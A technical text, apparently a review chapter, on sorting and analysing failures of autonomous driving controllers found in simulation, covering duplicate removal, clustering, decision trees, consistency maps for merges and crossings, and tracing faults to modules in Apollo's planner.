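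Shortening a failing test can also make its result more consistent. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, remove parts of a failing test and rerun the rest several times to check that it still fails in the same way. The shortened tests often failed more reliably than the originals. The study covered a lift controller, a mobile robot and a robot arm, but the same approach should work for a driving test with twenty background cars, most of which play no part in the crash.

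### Removing duplicates

Starting conditions don't reliably show which failures are duplicates. In the unstable motorway cut-in, identical settings led to two different collisions, and different starting gaps can lead to the same one. Humeniuk and colleagues instead compare the last eight steps before the collision. They describe each step with three numbers for the cars' relative positions and speeds, scaled to similar ranges, which gives 24 numbers per failure. The distance between two failures is the square root of the summed squared differences between these numbers, and two failures closer than a threshold count as duplicates. They set the threshold using about 100 scenarios they had hand-picked as similar or distinct.

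The number of failures left after removing duplicates can depend on the order in which the program compares them. Suppose the threshold is 0.2, and failures A and B differ by 0.04 in each of the 24 numbers. Their distance is 0.04 × √24 = 0.196, so they are duplicates. If C differs from B by the same amount in the same direction, B and C are also duplicates, but A and C are 0.39 apart. If the program starts with A, it removes B and keeps C, leaving two failures, but if it starts with B, it removes A and C, leaving one. Comparing the failures in a fixed order, such as the most severe first, at least makes the count repeatable.

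The eight-step window also leaves out earlier causes. A controller might brake late in one run because it lost track of the car ahead and in another because it was preparing to overtake, yet the last eight steps of both runs could look the same. The team should therefore keep the duplicates and rerun some of them after a repair.

### Sorting by the sequence of events

After removing duplicates, Humeniuk and colleagues group failures that have similar events in a similar order. They detect events in each run with signal temporal logic rules and give each event a code. For example, 2 means the ego vehicle cuts in, 6 means the other car cuts in, and 7 means the other car brakes ahead in the same lane. A step with no listed event gets 0, and a collision gets 999.

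They compare two sequences by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Here are three invented failures:

| Failure | Sequence | Distance from A | Link weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: other car cuts in, then brakes | 0, 0, 6, 0, 7, 7, 999 | – | – |
| B: the same, with different timing | 0, 6, 0, 0, 7, 999 | 2 | 0.33 |
| C: ego vehicle cuts in | 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 999 | 4 | 0.20 |

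Deleting the first 0 from A and changing its first 7 to a 0 gives B, so the distance is 2. Turning A into C takes four substitutions.

The program then links each failure to its *k* nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight of 1 / (1 + distance). In the resulting graph, similar failures form densely linked groups. The Leiden algorithm finds these groups by looking for the division with the highest modularity, which is the share of link weight inside groups minus the share expected if links were random. Suppose six failures form two triangles joined by a single link, and all seven links have equal weight. Treating each triangle as a group puts 6/7 of the weight inside groups, compared with 1/2 for random links, so the modularity is about 0.36. Putting all six failures in one group gives a modularity of 1 − 1 = 0, so the algorithm chooses two groups.

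For each of the two controllers, this reduced about 200 failures to about 12 modes. Humeniuk and colleagues watched recordings from the main clusters and described these patterns:

- The ego vehicle changes lane into a car beside it.
- The car ahead slows down and the ego vehicle doesn't brake.
- The ego vehicle cuts in with too little room, and the car behind hits it.
- The ego vehicle copies the other car's lane change too closely and hits its side.
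- The ego vehicle moves over to avoid the other car, then changes lane while that car is still alongside. Only the second controller did this.

Most of the 12 modes are unsafe lane changes, so they may come from far fewer than 12 faults. Counting modes instead of failures also changes how effective a search appears. For the second controller, a genetic search over starting conditions found 31% more failures than a random search. Across both controllers, it found only about 10% more modes, and that difference was not statistically significant.

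One weakness of the coding is that uneventful steps count as much as events. Adding four zeros to A before the cut-in would put it at a distance of 4 from the original, as far away as C, even though the same things happen. Merging repeated codes fixes this. A and B both become 0, 6, 0, 7, 999, so the distance between them is 0, and C is 2 away. However, merging also makes a brief tap on the brakes look the same as a long stop.

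The other weakness is that the method adds the codes of events that happen in the same step, so different combinations can get the same total. A car that brakes while cutting in gets 6 + 7 = 13, and a car that brakes while leaving the lane also gets 13, from 5 (cutting out) + 8 (braking in a different lane). Giving each combination its own code would distinguish them.

### Sorting by the shape of the disturbance

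Events are less useful when the traffic hardly varies and the failures come from sensor error, as in Warner and colleagues' truck study. Each failure in that study is a list of errors in the other vehicle's perceived position, one for each time step. The study used principal component analysis to find the patterns along which these lists differ most. Suppose three crashes have sideways errors of (0.1, 0.5, 1.0), (0.2, 1.0, 2.0) and (0.3, 1.5, 3.0) metres over three steps. The second and third lists are two and three times the first, so a single component explains all of the variance, and one number describes each crash.

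The researchers applied this to 300 failures from the adversary they had trained with adaptive stress testing. They sorted the components into three clusters and converted each cluster back into a sequence of errors, which they call an "eigenfailure". When they injected these sequences into the simulation, the truck crashed in every scenario they tried. This check is useful because it shows that the categories can be used to reproduce failures as well as summarise them. A stronger test would also inject errors of the same size in shuffled order. If those caused crashes too, the size of the errors would matter more than their pattern.

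The sideways errors were very similar across failures. The errors along the road varied much more, and the first three components explained only 40% of their variance. Warner and colleagues conclude from the clusters that errors along the road have the larger effect on the outcome. That doesn't follow, because only errors that the crash depends on have to be similar across failures. Their finding that a leftward error is necessary for the crash suggests that the sideways errors matter more. Replaying the failures with one kind of error set to zero would show which kind has the larger effect.

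The three clusters also come from a single adversary, and the eigenfailures include its tendency to add an unnecessary rightward shift. A team should run the analysis on failures from several independent searches and be suspicious of any pattern found in only one.

### Sorting by conditions with a decision tree

Event sequences and error patterns describe how a failure unfolds. A decision tree describes when to expect one, by separating failing runs from passing ones according to their conditions. Suppose a controller starts braking 1.5 seconds after another car cuts in, at 6 metres per second squared, and the team has ten runs:

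| Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Time to collision (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4 | 2.75 | pass |
| 17 | 4 | 4.25 | pass |
| 11 | 8 | 1.38 | crash |
| 17 | 8 | 2.13 | crash |
| 23 | 8 | 2.88 | pass |
| 29 | 8 | 3.63 | pass |
| 17 | 12 | 1.42 | crash |
| 23 | 12 | 1.92 | crash |
| 29 | 12 | 2.42 | crash |
| 35 | 12 | 2.92 | pass |

All five crashes were avoidable under the fixed rule in Regulation 157.

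The tree tries every threshold on every feature and keeps the one that best separates crashes from passes. A common measure of how mixed a group is, called Gini impurity, is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of crashes. It is 0.5 for all ten runs. Given only the gap and the closing speed, the best first split is a closing speed of 6 metres per second. It puts two passes on one side and five crashes and three passes on the other, which lowers the average impurity to 0.375. Splitting at a gap of 20 metres would lower it only to 0.48. The tree then splits each mixed group again until none is left, which gives this rule:

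*crash if closing speed > 6 and gap < 20, or if closing speed > 10 and gap < 32.*

If the team adds time to collision as a feature, one split is enough. It predicts a crash when the time to collision is below about 2.6 seconds. This rule is easier to understand and points more directly to late braking, but it is still sometimes wrong. At a closing speed of 4 metres per second and a gap of 8.8 metres, the time to collision is 2.2 seconds, so the rule predicts a crash, but the controller stops closing in with 1.5 metres left. The team should test any such rule on new runs near its boundary.

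Real failures are much harder to separate. For each of five traffic scenarios, Naziri and Stocco trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict which encounters in passing runs would become collisions after Foresee altered them. Its features were the minimum time to collision, the distance and the relative speed. Recall, the share of real failures that were predicted, was 0.64 to 0.86 in four scenarios and 0.31 in the fifth. Precision, the share of predicted failures that were real, was only 0.12 to 0.41.

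Suppose 50 of 1,000 encounters lead to a failure. A forest with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.2 flags 200 encounters, of which 40 fail. Testing only those 200 makes each run four times as likely to find a failure, so the forest is useful for choosing tests. It does not reliably describe when the controller fails, because four out of five encounters it flags do not lead to a failure.

Some of the thresholds are also hard to believe. In one scenario, failures occurred with a time to collision above 1,482 seconds and a distance above 150 metres. Naziri and Stocco take rules like this as evidence that failures come from subtle combinations of conditions. But two road users 25 minutes from colliding can hardly collide within a ten-second clip unless one does something the features don't describe. More likely, the features describe the wrong moment or vehicle, or the forest has fitted noise.

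### How the choice of features decides the categories

The same failures can fall into different categories depending on how they are sorted. Naziri and Stocco sort collisions by what the ego vehicle hit and where. When they tested Apollo, a modular controller, 21 of its 30 failures were collisions with objects such as walls and poles. The perception system did sometimes miss objects, as this category suggests, but the trouble began when a nearby car cut into Apollo's lane. The planner swerved sharply, the control module overcorrected, and the car weaved until it left the lane. Sorting by events would have put these failures with the cut-ins. A team with access to the code could also sort failures by the messages that the modules exchange, which helps trace each failure to a component.

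The right features for sorting failures depend on the purpose. Someone repairing the planner needs categories based on events, while someone choosing sensors needs categories based on sensor errors. It is worth sorting the failures in two ways and looking closely at any category from the first sorting whose failures fall into different categories in the second.

### Checking the categories

A team can check the categories by comparing them with labels that people have assigned by hand. Humeniuk and colleagues labelled about 100 scenarios in seven groups and adjusted their method until its clusters matched. Since they used these labels for tuning, the match is weak evidence that the method will sort new failures well. A team should tune the method on half of its labels and test it on the rest. It should also have two people label the same failures independently, because how often they agree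 limits how closely the program can be expected to match their labels.

A simple measure of agreement between people's labels and the program's clusters is the share of all pairs of failures that both put in the same group or both put in different groups. With 98 failures in seven equal groups, 87% of pairs belong in different groups, so a useless method that gave every failure its own category would score 87%. The team should instead report what share of the pairs grouped together by people were also grouped together by the program, and what share of the pairs grouped together by the program were also grouped together by people.

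Another way to check a clustering method is to plant a known fault and see whether a cluster matches it. Speth, Jasper and colleagues did this with a network that recognises traffic signs in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*. They gave training images with bright edges the wrong labels, then clustered the images the network got wrong. For one type of sign, a cluster of 385 images lay 0.41 from the average of images with the planted fault. In a network without the fault, every cluster was more than 1.09 away, so the closer cluster would not have appeared without the fault. Their clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, can also leave unusual failures unclustered, whereas Leiden puts every failure in a group, where unusual ones may go unnoticed.

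To test a sorting method, a team could plant two faults in a driving controller, such as late braking and ignoring wet roads, and check whether the method puts the resulting failures in separate categories. If it groups them together, the team should expect it to merge real faults as well.

### Why the largest category may not be the most common on the road

The number of failures in a category depends on how often the search tested that situation. Suppose a search finds 90 failures in 900 runs of close cut-ins and 20 failures in 100 runs of lane changes by the ego vehicle. The cut-in category is more than four times as large, but the controller failed in 10% of the cut-ins and 20% of the lane changes. If such lane changes are also ten times as common in real traffic, and if the runs are typical of both situations, the smaller category would cause 20 times as many crashes. Category sizes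 are even less meaningful when the search is guided, because it keeps returning to conditions that have already produced failures. Removing duplicates doesn't correct for this uneven testing.

Switching off one kind of disturbance can show whether it created a category of failure. In Foresee's tests on four additional maps, 181 of 291 collisions were sideways collisions with another vehicle. Foresee's changes to other cars' steering could explain this, but 34 of 46 collisions were also sideways when Naziri and Stocco ran clips in heavy rain and fog without altering any vehicle. The two controllers seem prone to this kind of crash, although Foresee also makes it more likely by selecting moments when another road user is close. When choosing what to repair first, a team should therefore consider how severe the failures are and how often their conditions occur in traffic recordings, and give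 little weight to the number of fail cases.

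## What the spread of failures across conditions shows

A list of failures leaves out the tests that passed. A team can map both by varying two or three conditions, keeping everything else fixed, and marking each combination as a pass or a failure. On this map, a crash surrounded by passes indicates a different problem from a crash inside a solid band of crashes, even if the two recordings look alike.

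Li and colleagues use such maps for merging and crossing, where the ego vehicle has to give way. Another car approaches on the priority road, and its path meets the ego vehicle's at the conflict point. A third car is stationary on the ego vehicle's route beyond that point. The ego vehicle can wait for the approaching car or go first. One axis of the map is the approaching car's distance from the conflict point, and the other is the length of free road between that point and the stationary car.

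### The hardest case that is still safe

To read the map, the tester has to know where the ego vehicle can go first. Li and colleagues count one test case as harder than another if every way of driving that is safe in the harder case is also safe in the easier one. For a given starting position and speed of the ego vehicle, bringing the approaching car closer, making it faster, or moving the stationary car closer to the conflict point can only remove safe options. The tester therefore has the approaching car drive at the speed limit throughout and looks for the smallest values of the two cars' distances at which the ego vehicle can still go first.

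Suppose the ego vehicle is 10 metres from the conflict point and travelling at 5 metres per second. It accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and brakes at 6, and the other car approaches at 15 metres per second. At full acceleration, the time *t* to reach the point satisfies

5*t* + ½ × 2 × *t*² = 10,

which gives 1.53 seconds. In that time the other car covers 15 × 1.53 = 23.0 metres, so it must start at least that far away. The ego vehicle arrives at 5 + 2 × 1.53 = 8.06 metres per second and then needs 8.06² / (2 × 6) = 5.4 metres to stop behind the stationary car. The hardest safe case for going first therefore has the other car 23.0 metres away and 5.4 metres of free road. If the other car is closer, the ego vehicle has to wait, which it can do because it needs only 2.1 metres to stop.

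At a constant 5 metres per second, the ego vehicle reaches the conflict point in 2 seconds, while the other car covers 30 metres. If the other car starts more than 30 metres away, a controller that ignores it also gets through, so counting the pass as evidence of safety would be a false acceptance. Going first safely is therefore informative only when the other car starts between 23.0 and 30 metres away, a band it crosses in less than half a second. A crash or a needless stop would still be worth recording beyond 30 metres.

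This calculation treats the cars as points. If the other car were 23.0 metres away, both would reach the conflict point at the same moment. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, by the same researchers, uses stricter conditions. At a crossing, the ego vehicle must leave the whole junction before the other car enters it. If the junction is 20 metres long, the ego vehicle needs 3.52 seconds to cover 30 metres, so the other car must be at least 52.8 metres away. At a merge, the other car must also have room to stop before the merge point, which adds 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.8 metres and brings the minimum to 41.7 metres. A team should use these stricter conditions, because under the simpler calculation a controller would be faulted for waiting when going first was unsafe.

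The figure of 5.4 metres of free road is exact only if the ego vehicle accelerates fully. With the other car 28 metres away, the ego vehicle could accelerate at just 0.4 metres per second squared, arrive at 5.7 metres per second and stop within 2.8 metres. A controller that goes first with 3 metres free may therefore be right.

### Four kinds of failure

These are the results of an invented controller in the 10-metre example:

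| Other car's distance | 6 m free | 12 m free | 24 m free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | waits | waits | waits |
| 20 m | crash | crash | crash |
| 24 m | goes safely | goes safely | goes safely |
| 26 m | goes safely | crash | goes safely |
| 28 m | goes safely | goes safely | waits |

The crashes at 20 metres occur where the controller switches from waiting to going. It switches too early, because even full acceleration would not get the vehicle to the conflict point in time.

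The crash at 26 metres is an easier-case failure, because the controller had already gone safely when the other car was closer and there was less free road ahead. The stop at 28 metres is needless waiting, for the same reason. Failure everywhere means the controller gets the whole map wrong from a given starting position and speed, for example because it never goes.

A team that kept only the four crashes would miss the needless stop and might put all four crashes in one category. The map suggests two faults, one in how the controller estimates time and distance and another largely unrelated to either.

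Li and colleagues call a controller rational if, whenever it passes a case, it also passes every easier one. Easier-case failures and needless waiting violate this property, but switch failures do not.

### Maps of real controllers

A full grid wastes runs in regions where nothing changes. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing* starts with steps of 40 metres and adds tests where the outcome changes from waiting to going. When the modular controller Apollo merged from a standstill, it waited with the other car 80 metres away and went safely at 120 metres, so the 40-metre steps alone would have revealed no crash. The added tests found crashes at 90 metres whenever the stationary car beyond the merge point was at least 90 metres past it. Apollo stood still at first, then pulled out just as the other car reached the merge point. It waited at 85 metres and went safely at 95.

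One run per case is not enough for learned controllers. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) ran each case five times because the CARLA simulator can produce different sensor data for the same situation. The resulting maps for merging look very different from one another.

MILE, whose neural network outputs steering and acceleration directly, had switch failures in a clearly bounded range of distances. Starting from a standstill with free road ahead, it waited when the other car was up to 7.5 metres away, crashed in all five runs at 10 metres, and merged safely from 12.5 metres on.

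Transfuser also has switch failures, but its crashes in easier merges form a column where the stationary car was 440 metres past the merge point. Hardly anything went wrong when it was at 400 or 480 metres. A car that far away can't affect a merge, especially since Transfuser drives at 4 metres per second at most and would take almost two minutes to reach it. According to Li and colleagues, these crashes came after the merge, when one car failed to follow the other safely. The cause may therefore be specific to that stretch of road, and could lie in the controller or the simulator. Testing the same following manoeuvre elsewhere on the map would help show whether the location matters.

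InterFuser's crashes in easier merges are scattered, and each one that Li and colleagues list happened in only one of five runs. In these crashes, the other car, also driven by an autopilot, failed to stop behind the ego vehicle. Such scattered failures may not depend on the conditions. If every easy merge had a 1% chance of such a crash, five runs in each of 100 cases would produce about five cases with a crash (1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%). On the map, the controller would appear to pass hard cases and fail easier ones, even though its chance of failing was the same everywhere. Before looking for a cause in the conditions, the team should rerun the failing cases and their neighbours, say fifty times each, and compare the rates.

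The other car can also create needless waiting. When Apollo approached a merge at 15 metres per second, it went first with the other car 65 to 80 metres away in most cases, waited at 90 to 150 metres, and went first again from 160 metres. The other car's behaviour explains why Apollo went first at 70 metres but waited at 120, which looks irrational. Apollo stopped at the edge of the main road in both cases. At 120 metres, the other car had time to move sideways within its lane and drive past. At 70 metres it didn't have time, so it stopped and let Apollo in. Comparing easier and harder cases assumes that the other car behaves the same way in both, which was not true here.

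### Results for eight controllers

Li and colleagues compiled results for four modular controllers (Apollo, Autoware and the controllers that come with the CARLA and LGSVL simulators) and four learned ones. LMDrive, the only learned controller not yet mentioned, is built around a large language model. In the table, percentages are shares of all test cases, and fractions count the starting states from which a controller failed everywhere.

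| Controller | Merge | Lane change | Crossing with yield sign | Crossing with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | switch 0.8%, needless waiting 12.7% | switch 29.4%, easier case 3.9% | switch 55.4% | switch 27.9% |
| Autoware | switch 18.0% | never goes (4/4) | switch 61.2% | switch 16.7% |
| CARLA | switch 9.0% | switch 17.5%, never goes (2/4) | switch 47.5% | never goes (2/4) |
| LGSVL | switch 31.5% | switch 10.5% | switch 58.1% | unsafe (4/4) |
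| InterFuser | switch 5.1%, easier case 1.7% | switch 12.5%, easier case 3.8% | switch 65.5% | switch 6.7% |
| MILE | switch 9.5% | never goes (2/2) | switch 60.3% | switch 16.0%, easier case 7.3% |
| Transfuser | switch 6.8%, easier case 4.2% | never goes (2/2) | switch 71.5% | never goes (2/2) |
| LMDrive | switch 2.5%, easier case 4.9% | never goes (2/2) | unsafe (2/2) | unsafe (2/2) |

LMDrive's row is uncertain because the paper's text reports unsafe driving at the yield sign from only one of the two starting states and reports wrong turns at both kinds of crossing.

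All eight controllers had switch failures, most commonly at yield signs. Transfuser's 71.5% failure rate includes runs without a collision. At a crossing, a run fails if both cars are in the junction at once, even if they never touch, and most of Transfuser's failures there were of this kind. The rate also depends on the range of distances tested. Transfuser failed almost every test with the other car up to 25 metres away and hardly any from 35 metres to the 40-metre limit. If the tests had continued to 80 metres in steps of 5, its failure rate would have been about 40%.

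All four learned controllers had easier-case failures, but only one modular controller did. The comparison is uneven because the researchers made only the modular controllers' results repeatable. They changed Autoware's scheduling, switched off Apollo's multithreading and fixed the random settings of the other two. The learned controllers kept their variability and ran every case five times. The crashes behind InterFuser's 1.7% happened in one run out of five, so that figure must count a case as failed after a single bad run. Repeating the modular tests with the variability switched back on would show how much of the difference remains.

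Failure in every condition can also reflect very different problems. MILE never changed lane, and further tests showed that it couldn't do so even on an empty road. Transfuser never changed lane either, partly because the test placed the stationary car in its lane 1.9 metres ahead, and it needs at least 45 metres. At the traffic lights, Transfuser had five seconds to clear a 20-metre junction from 1.9 metres back. That takes 5.5 seconds at its top speed, so waiting was the only legal choice, but the table lists it as a failure.

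A map that shows few failures can also mislead. InterFuser passed nearly every traffic-light case, but each case began as the light turned from green to yellow, with enough time to cross. Li and colleagues looked more closely and found that InterFuser and MILE both drive through red lights. A controller that ignores traffic lights would do well on this map because the map's axes don't include the colour of the light.

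### Why the start of a test matters

A single long run covers every moment within it only if the controller is determinate, meaning that a run restarted from any point along the way continues as the original did. A car that brakes safely from 30 metres per second passes through 27.5 on the way, so if its controller is determinate, a separate test from 27.5 is unnecessary. Determinacy is weaker than determinism, because a determinate controller may choose between manoeuvres as long as it carries out the chosen one consistently.

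All eight controllers lacked determinacy when accelerating, and all but LGSVL lacked it when braking. Apollo needed 26.0 metres more to stop when it started braking at 27.5 metres per second than when it passed through that speed while braking from 30. For Autoware, the difference was 22.1 metres.

This is because the braking rate depends on how long the car has been braking. Apollo increases its deceleration by at most 4 metres per second squared each second, so it takes 1.5 seconds to reach its maximum of 6. In that time, a car that starts at 15 metres per second travels 20 metres and slows to 10.5. A car already braking at the maximum loses the same speed in less than 10 metres. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing* reports that a car needs 31.7 metres to stop from 15 metres per second if it has just started braking, and 20.4 metres if it has been braking since it was travelling at 20.

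A controller that accelerates inconsistently can pass one test and crash in another that starts partway through the first. In one test with a yield sign, CARLA's controller started at 5 metres per second with the other car 27.6 metres away, and crossed safely. Partway through, it was travelling at 6.3 metres per second and the other car was 20.75 metres away. When Li and colleagues started a new test from that state, the controller accelerated more gently and crashed.

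It is debatable whether this is a fault in the controller. The state in these tests contains positions and speeds but not how hard the car is already braking or accelerating. Real brakes take time to build up force, so a car at 27.5 metres per second with its brakes off is in a different situation from one already slowing down at that speed. If the state included the current deceleration, much of the inconsistency would probably disappear. Even so, a pass from 30 metres per second is no evidence that the car can stop for a pedestrian who steps out while the car is cruising at 27.5. A team should test braking from every speed at which a hazard could appear, and record the current acceleration with each fail case.

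### What passing the hardest case is worth

Testing would take far fewer runs if controllers were rational and determinate. Testing Transfuser on two merge maps took about 300 cases, or 1,500 runs. For a rational controller, a few cases near the hardest safe one would be enough for each starting state. For a determinate one, the tester could also skip every starting state that an earlier run had passed through.

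Covering a range of speeds at once further reduces the number of tests needed. A slower ego vehicle takes longer to reach the conflict point, and a faster one needs more room to stop. In the 10-metre example, starting at 4 metres per second takes 1.74 seconds, so the other car must be 26.1 metres away. Starting at 5 metres per second requires 5.4 metres of free road. With both distances in place, the ego vehicle can go first from any starting speed between 4 and 5 metres per second, and passing the tests at those two speeds would cover the whole interval. This leaves a small gap in coverage, because cases that start at 5 metres per second with the other car between 23.0 and 26.1 metres away remain untested.

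None of this holds for a controller that can fail an easier case after passing a harder one. Passing the hard cases then doesn't prove that the rest of the map is safe. Hard cases are still a good place to look for faults, because switch failures outnumber easier-case failures wherever the table lists both kinds, except in LMDrive's merges. Li and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that a high number of easier-case failures makes critical testing "completely ineffective".

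A team should run some of its tests on easy cases chosen at random. If 4% of easy cases cause failures, 74 random tests have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If those cases cause failures only some of the time, reaching the same chance takes more tests.

The team can also check consistency without calculating the hardest case, by rotating a whole scene on the map, with all distances and speeds unchanged, and seeing whether the verdict changes. The modular controllers passed some cases but failed the rotated versions. The team can also add a car that shouldn't matter. LMDrive merged ahead of a car 35 metres away, but waited for both cars to pass when the researchers added another 45 metres away. These checks need only two runs per case, or a few more if the controller is unstable.

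### Whether the conclusion applies to better controllers

Li and colleagues conclude that the safety guarantees required of autonomous vehicles seem impossible unless developers design controllers to be rational and determinate. However, these eight are research or open-source systems, and the learned ones have top speeds of 4 to 6.5 metres per second, slower than many cyclists. The commercial truck controller that Warner and colleagues tested was much harder to crash than a simple academic model, so the percentages in the table provide very little evidence about commercial vehicles. The logical point still applies to them, since a company that tests only the hardest cases is relying on its controller being rational, whether or not it has checked.

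The scenarios are also simple, with at most three or four vehicles and other drivers who obey the rules, so failing in them is a bad sign for a controller. But the method may not extend to busier traffic, because it needs a clear order from easy to hard. With cars approaching from both sides, delaying one of them might open a gap ahead of it and close the gap behind it, so neither timing would be harder than the other. The maps also don't cover pedestrians, sensor errors or roadworks, so a controller could be perfectly rational on all four and still drive into a construction closure.

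The standard of proof is also open to question. Li and colleagues want about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. At 25 miles per hour, the death rate of American drivers is 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so Li and colleagues' limit is 27 times stricter even if every failure were fatal. Statistical evidence may be enough for a less demanding target. Waymo's road record, for example, is evidence of safety whether or not its controller has either property.

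It is less clear whether developers of learned controllers can be held to these properties. Li and colleagues find it hard to imagine how developers could guarantee rationality in an end-to-end system. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) favours modular designs that combine learning with explicit reasoning, and argues that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee such low failure rates. The results for the eight controllers only modestly support modular designs. The modular controllers failed less often in easier cases, but three of the four braked inconsistently, and LGSVL's controller was unsafe at traffic lights from every starting state.

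The two properties probably need to be handled differently. InterFuser, Transfuser and LMDrive all plan a path with a neural network and pass it to a conventional control module, which sets the braking. Engineers could make that module more consistent without retraining the network. Rationality depends on when the network plans for the car to go, and a rule-based check on those plans does not guarantee it. InterFuser has a module that adjusts its speed for nearby vehicles, but it still drove into junctions in front of the other car. For decisions like these, a developer can measure how often the controller fails easier cases and set a limit on that rate, but would still need to test the easier cases again after the next software update.

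## Tracing failures to components of a modular controller and patching them

A map of passes and crashes shows when a controller fails, but to repair it, an engineer also needs to know which part of the software to change. In a modular controller, the engineer starts with the log of what each module sent to the next.

Researchers have studied locating and repairing faults in driving systems far less than searching for failures. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) found only 15 papers from 2015 to early 2025 on locating, explaining or repairing such faults. One difficulty it describes is that each module runs hundreds or thousands of times in a single closed-loop test. An early perception error can put the car in a position where a sound planner produces a strange path several seconds later.

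### Replacing one module's output

The most direct way to find the responsible module is a form of counterfactual replay:

1. Replay the fail case and log every module's output, along with the true positions and speeds from the simulator.
2. Find the first moment at which a module's output was wrong in a way that could have led to the crash.
3. Run the case again and, from that moment on, replace that module's output with the correct one.
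4. If the crash disappears, the module contributed to it. If not, restore the module and try the next one.

In the earlier cut-in, the ego vehicle travels at 30 metres per second when another car enters its lane 15 metres ahead at 22 metres per second. The ego vehicle has to start braking within 1.2 seconds to avoid a crash. Suppose four controllers all crash in this scenario. The perception delay is the time from the cut-in until the object list shows the other car in the ego vehicle's lane, and the planning delay is the time from then until braking starts. The replacement perception component sends true positions immediately. The replacement planner brakes 0.2 seconds after the object list shows the car in the lane.

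| Controller | Perception delay | Planning delay | Braking starts | With true positions | With replacement planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 s | 0.3 s | 1.5 s, crash | 0.3 s, pass | 1.4 s, crash |
| B | 0.2 s | 1.3 s | 1.5 s, crash | 1.3 s, crash | 0.4 s, pass |
| C | 0.7 s | 0.8 s | 1.5 s, crash | 0.8 s, pass | 0.9 s, pass |
| D | 1.3 s | 1.3 s | not before impact | 1.3 s, crash | 1.5 s, crash |

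Controllers A, B and C start braking at the same moment and hit the other car at the same speed, so their crashes look the same on video. The replays show that A has a perception fault and B a planning fault. In C, both modules contribute to the crash, and speeding up either one would prevent it. Preventing D's crash requires repairing both modules. Replacing only one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither of D's modules is at fault, so if no single replacement works, the team should try pairs.

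The result can depend on what replaces the component. For perception, the replacement is the simulator's ground truth. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) does this by feeding true object data from a traffic simulator directly into Autoware's planning modules. The data should arrive with the same delay as a working perception module's output, or the swap will also hide timing faults elsewhere. For prediction, the other car's recorded path can serve as ground truth if that car follows a script.

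Planning has no single correct output. The replacement planner must work from the same inputs as the original, including any errors in them. If it braked at the moment of the cut-in regardless of the perception output, all four controllers would pass and the planner would appear to be at fault even in A.

It is also worth doing a control run, in which the team routes the module's own output through the replacement code and checks that the crash still happens. If it doesn't, the replacement code has probably changed the timing, and the team can't draw conclusions from the other replays.

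### Harmless errors and shared blame

Finding the first relevant error is hard because modules make errors all the time, and most do no harm. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) took 100 runs in which Pylot, an open-source modular controller, did not fail, and added random errors to one module's output at a time. Shifting predicted positions by up to 0.1 metres caused failures in about 1% of runs. Even with shifts of up to a metre, more than half of the runs passed. An error logged shortly before a crash is therefore weak evidence of the cause until a replay confirms that it mattered.

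The module that visibly misbehaves may also be reacting to a fault elsewhere. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bug in Apollo. The prediction module wrongly forecast that an almost stationary car would move into the ego vehicle's path, so the planning module kept the ego vehicle behind it although there was room to overtake. A filter meant to discard unlikely lane changes by nearby cars was also discarding their more likely paths, and the prediction module picked a wrong one from those that remained.

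Crashes often seem to involve errors in more than one module. When Wang and colleagues ran two existing search tools on Pylot, they could not attribute 47 of the 98 crashes found by AV-Fuzzer, or 190 of the 265 found by BehAVExplor, to a single module, typically because several modules had made errors before the crash. However, they counted a prediction as wrong if it was off by more than about 0.1 metres. Errors of that size rarely cause failures, so many of these crashes may still have had one main cause.

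### Fifteen groups of failures in Apollo's planner

Even after a failure is traced to a module, there is still a lot of code to read. Apollo's prediction module alone has more than 29,000 lines. Messages from inside the module can narrow the search, and *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) used them to sort failures of the planner in Apollo 7.0.

This planner first classifies the situation as one of 14 scenes, such as following a lane or waiting at a stop sign. Each scene has stages, such as stopping, creeping forward and crossing, and each stage runs the tasks that compute a path. Kim and colleagues read the code to find the 80 possible transitions between scenes, including staying in the same one. They combined the 30 they could test with manoeuvres by one other car. A genetic search then varied that car's position, manoeuvre and speed. A run failed if the ego vehicle hit something,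 stood still for too long, or did not complete its journey or an emergency stop.

The 20,635 tests produced 520 hazardous behaviours. The researchers sorted these into 156 distinct cases using error codes, the planner's reported reason for stopping, whether it had rerouted, and similar data. After studying the cases, they grouped them under 15 causes. At most 113 of the 520 behaviours were collisions. In the rest, the car got stuck or failed to follow its instructions, so an oracle that checked only for collisions would have missed most of the hazardous behaviours.

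A few of the 15 causes point to a particular setting or condition in the code, but others, such as "NPC vehicle cut-in collision" (an NPC is a simulated road user), mainly describe what happened rather than why, and could each cover several faults.

In one group of 50 failures, the ego vehicle was in the rightmost of four lanes and had to reach the leftmost. Before planning a move into the next lane, Apollo checks that the centres of the two lanes are close enough together. The limit is half the width of each lane plus a buffer, here 1.75 + 1.75 + 0.3 = 3.8 metres. The measured distance was 3.88 metres, so the planner rejected the lane change without giving a warning, and the car never reached its destination.

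Kim and colleagues classify this as a configuration error. But two adjoining lanes that are each 3.5 metres wide should have centres 3.5 metres apart, so the map may be wrong too. Raising the buffer to 0.4 metres would allow this lane change with 2 centimetres to spare, but it would not correct any error in the map.

A second group of 48 failures involves a stop sign. To make the car stop, Apollo places a virtual wall in front of it, and only the stop-sign scene can remove that wall. In these runs the car was also trying to change lanes, and when the lane change failed, the planner computed a new route. Rerouting clears the planner's history and makes it classify the scene again. By then the front of the car had crossed the stop line, so the planner chose the lane-following scene, which can't remove the wall, and the car never moved again.

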